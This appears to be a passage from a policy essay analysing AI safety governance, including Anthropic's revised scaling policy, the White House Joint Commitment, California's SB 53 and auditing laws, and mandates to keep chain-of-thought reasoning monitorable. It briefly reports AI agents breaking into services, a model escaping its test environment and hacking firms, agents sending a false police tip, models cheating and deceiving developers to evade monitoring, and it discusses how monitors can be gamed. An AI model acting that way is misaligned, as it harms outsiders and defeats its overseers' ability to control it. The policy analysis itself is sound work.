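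The tracker might narrow the differences, because a company choosing an agent to manage its servers can now look up how often each model cheats. This gives developers whose models cheat most a commercial reason to improve.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Unlike reducing cheating, which makes a product more attractive, a pause keeps it off the market. Anthropic nevertheless promised in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if a model approached a new level of dangerous capability before adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

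The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the adoption game, a developer that adopts a measure alone loses money, and Anthropic adds that the public could lose too. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been tested.

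In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain evidence made them harder to persuade. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

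The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic has mostly kept its less expensive commitments and given up the more expensive ones. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. These include the classifiers, and Anthropic says it introduced the protections "at reasonable costs". Protection against theft of its models by states is now a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment of its own. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard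 if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to relax them if other developers fell short. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other developers strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Two developers following the old policy could both start with strong safeguards and keep them. If both follow the new policy and neither has a clear lead, each can wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

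Critics took the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some of them now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They think being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value its new reports on overall risk, due every three to six months. But they worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy is also easy to change, and Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May 2026.

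Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, because the company itself says the problem is collective, and a collective problem requires a collective remedy.

### The Joint Commitment

The leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress.

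The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Developers would adopt a measure that involves no such conflict even without an agreement, so an agreement matters for measures that do involve one. In the adoption game, such a measure needs a penalty or private gain of more than 2.

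The commitment also had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the companies accepted in December.

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
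| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for those safeguards into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The dates are an improvement because they make it possible to see whether a company has done these things. But most of these things take little effort. A company can hire an auditor in December without changing any of its models, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it can set them low enough to meet without any extra effort.

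An auditor needs some power over the company as well as access to it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including an obligation to fix what they find. An audit could still give each developer better evidence about what its rivals are doing. In the repeated game, faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain even without a penalty, if the companies publish enough of the findings for rivals to respond.

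Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The agreement's main advantage over a law is speed, since the companies signed it while Congress was at an impasse.

### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a more demanding arrangement, in which laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

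A shared limit addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because every participant would stop at the same point. It requires a measurement that rivals can check, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to need less written reasoning, so such a limit might also slow the loss of monitorability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. In an invented example of gaming, a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, for a perplexity of 4. Its developer then adds a step that halves both probabilities and spreads the remainder thinly over thousands of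 other words, which doubles the perplexity to 8. The model looks much weaker but can still write the same answers, because its ranking of the most likely words can stay the same.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

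Both companies say they want a common limit on the pace of development, or at least a way to discuss one, and Anthropic gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures. But neither company has to stop at any particular number. The hardest part of the proposal will come when a developer reaches a limit first and has to wait while its rivals catch up.

### When developers accepted a cost anyway

Contrary to the simple prediction, some developers have accepted burdens that did not make their products better for ordinary customers. Anthropic switched on its weapons classifiers in May 2025, a few months after it published a design that added almost a quarter to the computing needed to run a model. OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-in. It also published evidence that its new flagship was harder to monitor.

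Concern for reputation partly explains why developers adopt oversight without a legal duty. It should lead them to prefer measures that outsiders can see, such as classifiers and published tests, over hidden ones. That fits OpenAI's failure to monitor its hacking evaluations before July 2026. Reputation explains less well why OpenAI disclosed bad news about Astra, unless the company expected people to find out anyway. That is plausible, because the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before its release.

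The evidence that staff pressure works is weaker. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, because it wanted to test models quickly. Employees may have had more success in cases that never became public.

Developers may also be preparing for laws and lawsuits. A company that already follows a rule has less to change when the rule becomes law. Anthropic says it had hoped from the start that its policy would inform legislation, and some governments now require developers to publish similar frameworks. OpenAI backed a House bill that would require outside evaluators inside laboratories, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Conversely, the lack of new laws may have contributed to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic listed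 government inaction among several reasons for that decision, so it is unclear how much it counted.

The remaining explanation is that some leaders care about harm to outsiders and are willing to give up some profit to prevent it. In the adoption game, a developer that counts enough of the public benefit as its own will adopt the monitor even if its rival doesn't. Anthropic's decisions suggest that such concern is enough to make a developer adopt a classifier, but not enough to make it accept falling behind its rivals. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators get involved.

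A developer that adopts a safeguard early can also make it less expensive for others. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and within about a year its researchers had made them much cheaper to run. Because they published the method, a rival can now adopt a similar safeguard for far less than Anthropic first paid. Engineering can't reduce what a developer loses by pausing, and that loss becomes much smaller only if competitors pause too.

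## Which measures need a mandate and how mandates work

A law can bind all competitors at once, which no developer can do by pausing alone. In the adoption game, a law requiring both developers to run the monitor would leave both better off, although neither would run it on its own.

Many measures don't need a mandate. A law requiring developers to test a coding assistant's work would change little, because they already do it. A mandate matters for measures that mainly protect outsiders, or that put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals skip them. Pausing and letting outsiders read raw reasoning are such measures, as was monitoring hacking evaluations before July 2026.

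### What a law can require

A law can require developers to use a particular technique or achieve a particular result. It can also leave both to developers and require only that they disclose what they do, sometimes with an outside auditor to check.

Suppose a second model that reads everything an agent does adds 20% to the computing bill and catches every harmful action, while screening with a probe first saves money but misses some. The catch rates are invented.

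| What the law requires | What the developer runs | Extra computing | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model must read everything | Second model on all traffic | 20% | 100% |
| The developer must catch at least 90% | Second model on the 20% of traffic that the probe flags | 4% | 95% |
| The developer must publish its catch rate | Second model on the 5% of traffic that the probe flags | 1% | 80% |

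If the law requires a particular technique, an inspector can easily check whether a developer uses it. But the tax stays at 20% even after somebody finds a technique that would lower it, and developers have little reason to look for one. If the law requires a result instead, a developer keeps whatever it saves by lowering the tax, so it has a reason to look for better techniques. However, somebody has to measure the result, and a developer that knows the test can train for it.

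Disclosure adds the least burden, but it changes nothing by itself, since the developer in the last row can publish its 80% and carry on as before. It works through other people's reactions. A hospital might choose a rival with a better figure, or a competitor might notice sooner that a developer had skipped a measure, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

Each kind of law also needs a penalty that developers take seriously. If skipping a measure saves a developer G, and inspectors catch it with probability q, a fine F deters it when

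q × F > G.

The monitor in the earlier example cost $7.3 million a year. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of discovering that it was off, the fine would have to exceed $29 million. An audit that raised the chance to nine in ten would lower that to about $8 million.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year.

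These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

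Much of this writes into law what the leading companies already did. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted such frameworks, although some reported too little or too inconsistently. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the information in its usual system card.

The law mainly makes a developer's own promises enforceable. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. It is also far less than the $7.3 million a developer would save by switching off the monitor for a year, unless a court counted many violations. The law also protects whistleblowers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), which should make violations more likely to be discovered.

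Making a promise enforceable gives a developer a reason to promise less. If OpenAI's framework set a numerical limit on lost monitorability, OpenAI could be fined for releasing a model that exceeded it. The law also lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

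SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, with no reported injuries, could probably qualify only under the deception clause.

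*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require incident reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could report an incident on time without having saved the agents' chains of thought, a kind of record that was very useful to the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

The incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. This protects trade secrets and security, but customers and rivals can't react to what a particular company reported, so these duties put much less pressure on companies than disclosure normally does.

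*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's approach as a way of gathering evidence for later rules. Legislating too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The defence is reasonable, since a good rule about results requires good measurements, but it makes SB 53 more a preparation for stronger rules than a substitute for them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

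### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

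AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry must open by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry.

Both laws regulate auditors but not developers. SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted in July that California had never enacted an audit requirement, despite several proposals. An earlier draft of SB 53 contained one that would have started in 2030, a date the committee said was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

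Earlier, stronger versions of SB 813 would have protected a developer in court if an approved body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). At first certification was a defence against claims for injury or damage, and later it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either version would have given developers a private benefit from being audited, without the need for inspectors. But it would also have weakened liability, and a lax certifier could have sold legal protection without ensuring much safety.

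The signed law keeps a small part of this idea. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill partly because it feared this clause would push companies to buy audits to defend themselves. If it is right, the clause is the part of the law most likely to change what developers do.

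The timing is also awkward. The companies in the Joint Commitment promised to appoint auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before its registry has to open.

### Europe and Congress

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the code turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

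For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already publish some monitorability results, the filing mostly records what they already do. It could do more if the AI Office asked every developer for the same tests, because outsiders can't compare the companies' published figures. A regulator would also see bad results that a company preferred not to publish. But a developer can file a poor score and still release the model, so the filing doesn't by itself keep any reasoning readable.

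In the United States, a federal bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled in September 2026, the same month the companies signed the Joint Commitment. The bill would have required a measure that developers can decline under SB 813. The effect of the reviews on developers' models would have depended on what reviewers could do about a bad result.

### Readable reasoning as a legal duty

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers rules that go beyond reporting. It focuses mainly on designs that let a model reason without writing anything, and its proposed remedies depend on the size of the monitorability tax. If the tax is small, companies could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable. A government could also require readable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models, or buy only models that meet a standard. If such a rule would drive development abroad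 or leave domestic companies behind, governments might need an international agreement.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will lose by keeping their models' reasoning readable. The researchers asked an informal sample of people in technical AI safety how much more efficient unwritten reasoning would be by the time AI reached general human ability. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. At that ratio, a developer that kept its model's reasoning readable would need $10 billion of computing to match a rival that spent $1 billion. One of the researchers guessed that readable reasoning would probably lose out if unwritten reasoning were more than about three times as efficient.

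The looped model in the earlier hypothetical example had an advantage of only about 1.4 times, so a rule against such designs would give up little performance. A rule against fully private reasoning might be much harder to sustain, though it would also protect more.

A law regulating the technique could cap the number of steps a model computes in a row before it writes a token. Under a cap of 200, the example's looped model would pass with three runs through its 40 repeated layers (180 steps) and fail with four (220 steps). An inspector with access to the design could check this quickly. But the cap wouldn't affect the part of the decline that comes from better text prediction.

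A minimum monitorability score would cover every cause of the decline. But a developer whose release depended on the score would have a strong reason to train on it, creating the pressure Baker and colleagues warned about. A safer law would forbid training on the score and have outsiders run tests that the developer hasn't seen.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026) argue on accountability grounds that AI companies must not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise their systems. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and, according to LawAI, advised the European AI Office on its code of practice. The article lists several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms, and Anthropic's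 agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

If an AI agent sends the police a false tip, a court deciding who is responsible would want to know whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed someone's instruction or meant to mislead the police. The message might look the same in each case, but the agent's reasoning might differ. The developer may not want to preserve that reasoning, because a plaintiff could use it against the company. Accountability is therefore a better argument for mandating readable reasoning than catching bugs, which developers already have a reason to do.

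### Frozen rules, foreign rivals and faked compliance

GPT-6 Astra is the best example for critics of such a mandate. If a 2025 law had made developers rely on reading chains of thought, it would now require a check that reveals less than it did then. The Business Software Alliance similarly complains that official recognition under SB 813 could favour particular auditing methods before anyone knows which ones work.

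Regular review would help, and SB 53 already has a state department recommend changes to its main definitions every year. A law could also let developers replace readable reasoning once another method had been shown to work as well, much as the Frontier Model Forum's norm on architecture does. This answers most of the objection, but there is still the danger of a sudden change when the rule ends. If private reasoning were ten times as efficient, every developer could get a tenfold gain from chips it already owned, and nobody would have experience overseeing the result.

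Rivals abroad are harder to regulate. A country can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, but it has little control over what they do in their own laboratories. An article in War on the Rocks outlines an arrangement in which two countries would each pass laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run body would receive a narrow set of records or reports. The article notes that a country far enough ahead might see no advantage in joining.

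How much foreign competition matters depends on the size of the tax. At 1.4 times, a country could adopt the rule first without losing much, but at ten times, few governments would keep it for long if a rival ignored it. Foreign competition is a weak reason not to require incident reports and audits, since they barely slow a model's development.

Developers might also fake compliance. A dishonest operator could, for instance, show an auditor one model and serve customers another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready only if the company operating the model cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state.

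Most companies are not hostile states, and a company that attempted such a deception would need its employees to keep quiet. SB 53 makes this riskier by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting whistleblowers. These provisions can't help when a company is honest but its model's reasoning leaves something out.

A developer may also stay outside the law without faking anything. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ansari describes how a capability that takes that much training in one design might take only a hundredth as much in a design that does more computing for each answer. As developers improve designs that compute more per answer, a threshold based on training alone will probably miss more of the dangerous models.

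### Why OpenAI asked for a national rule

On the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, OpenAI wrote that it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. CIO Dive reports that the company called California's laws a step in the right direction. Two weeks earlier, the Business Software Alliance had opposed SB 813 and questioned whether California needed verification organisations yet. A trade group doesn't speak for every member, but the contrast shows that a company can support a mandate in public while its lobbyists resist a similar one.

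Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, while several industry associations opposed the bill or wanted changes. The committee's later analysis of SB 813 quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which compares frontier models to aircraft. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

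A leading company has a respectable reason to ask for a mandate, because it stops a less careful rival from gaining by skipping the measure. It also has selfish reasons. One national rule is cheaper to follow than a different rule in each state, and a company that already pays for testing would lose less from a mandate than a rival that doesn't. A fixed expense also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 1% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million and 0.01% at one that earned $50 billion.

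SB 53 mostly avoids this problem. Companies with revenue under $500 million don't have to publish a framework, although those that train a large enough model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. Training such a model is also expensive. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which comes to $140 million at $2 an hour. The $5 million audit would add less than 4% to that.

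The argument that mandates protect large companies is weak when audits apply only to the largest training runs. It would be stronger against a law that had no threshold or required a technique only a large company could build. SB 53 may also cover some small firms, because it counts a model's original training as well as later changes toward its threshold. On one reading, a start-up that modified someone else's very large open model would count as a frontier developer, subject to the law's lighter duties.

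### Whether regulation can pay for itself

In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that repay the cost of complying. If this *Porter hypothesis* applied to AI, a mandate could turn a positive alignment tax into a negative one.

Economists distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that rules encourage innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation more than repays the cost of the rules. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries with higher compliance costs later spent more on research, but found little sign that they produced more patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) used a survey of about 4,200 industrial plants in seven countries and found strong support for the weak version and none for the strong one. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) estimated that American air-quality rules lowered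 the productivity of polluting plants by a few per cent.

The earlier calculation about underused testing suggests why firms seldom profit from being regulated. The developer did best by spending 4 on testing, for a gain of 4. If carelessness had kept its spending at 1, its gain would have been 3, and a law requiring it to spend 4 would have raised that gain by 1. A law requiring 16, the best amount for everyone together, would have cut its gain to 0. The strong version can therefore hold only for a firm that has overlooked its own interest. OpenAI may have been such a firm when it left its hacking evaluations unmonitored.

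Binding a rival can also make a firm richer, as in the adoption game, but that gain comes from coordination and needs no innovation.

The weak version applies better to AI. Anthropic made its weapons classifiers much cheaper although no law required them, and a developer required to block the same share of dangerous answers would have a reason to look for similar savings. Readable reasoning is less promising. A factory that has to cut pollution can adopt any cleaner process, but a developer that has to keep reasoning readable must reject some of the most efficient designs. As research improves those designs, the efficiency lost by keeping reasoning readable could grow, even if developers comply as efficiently as they can.
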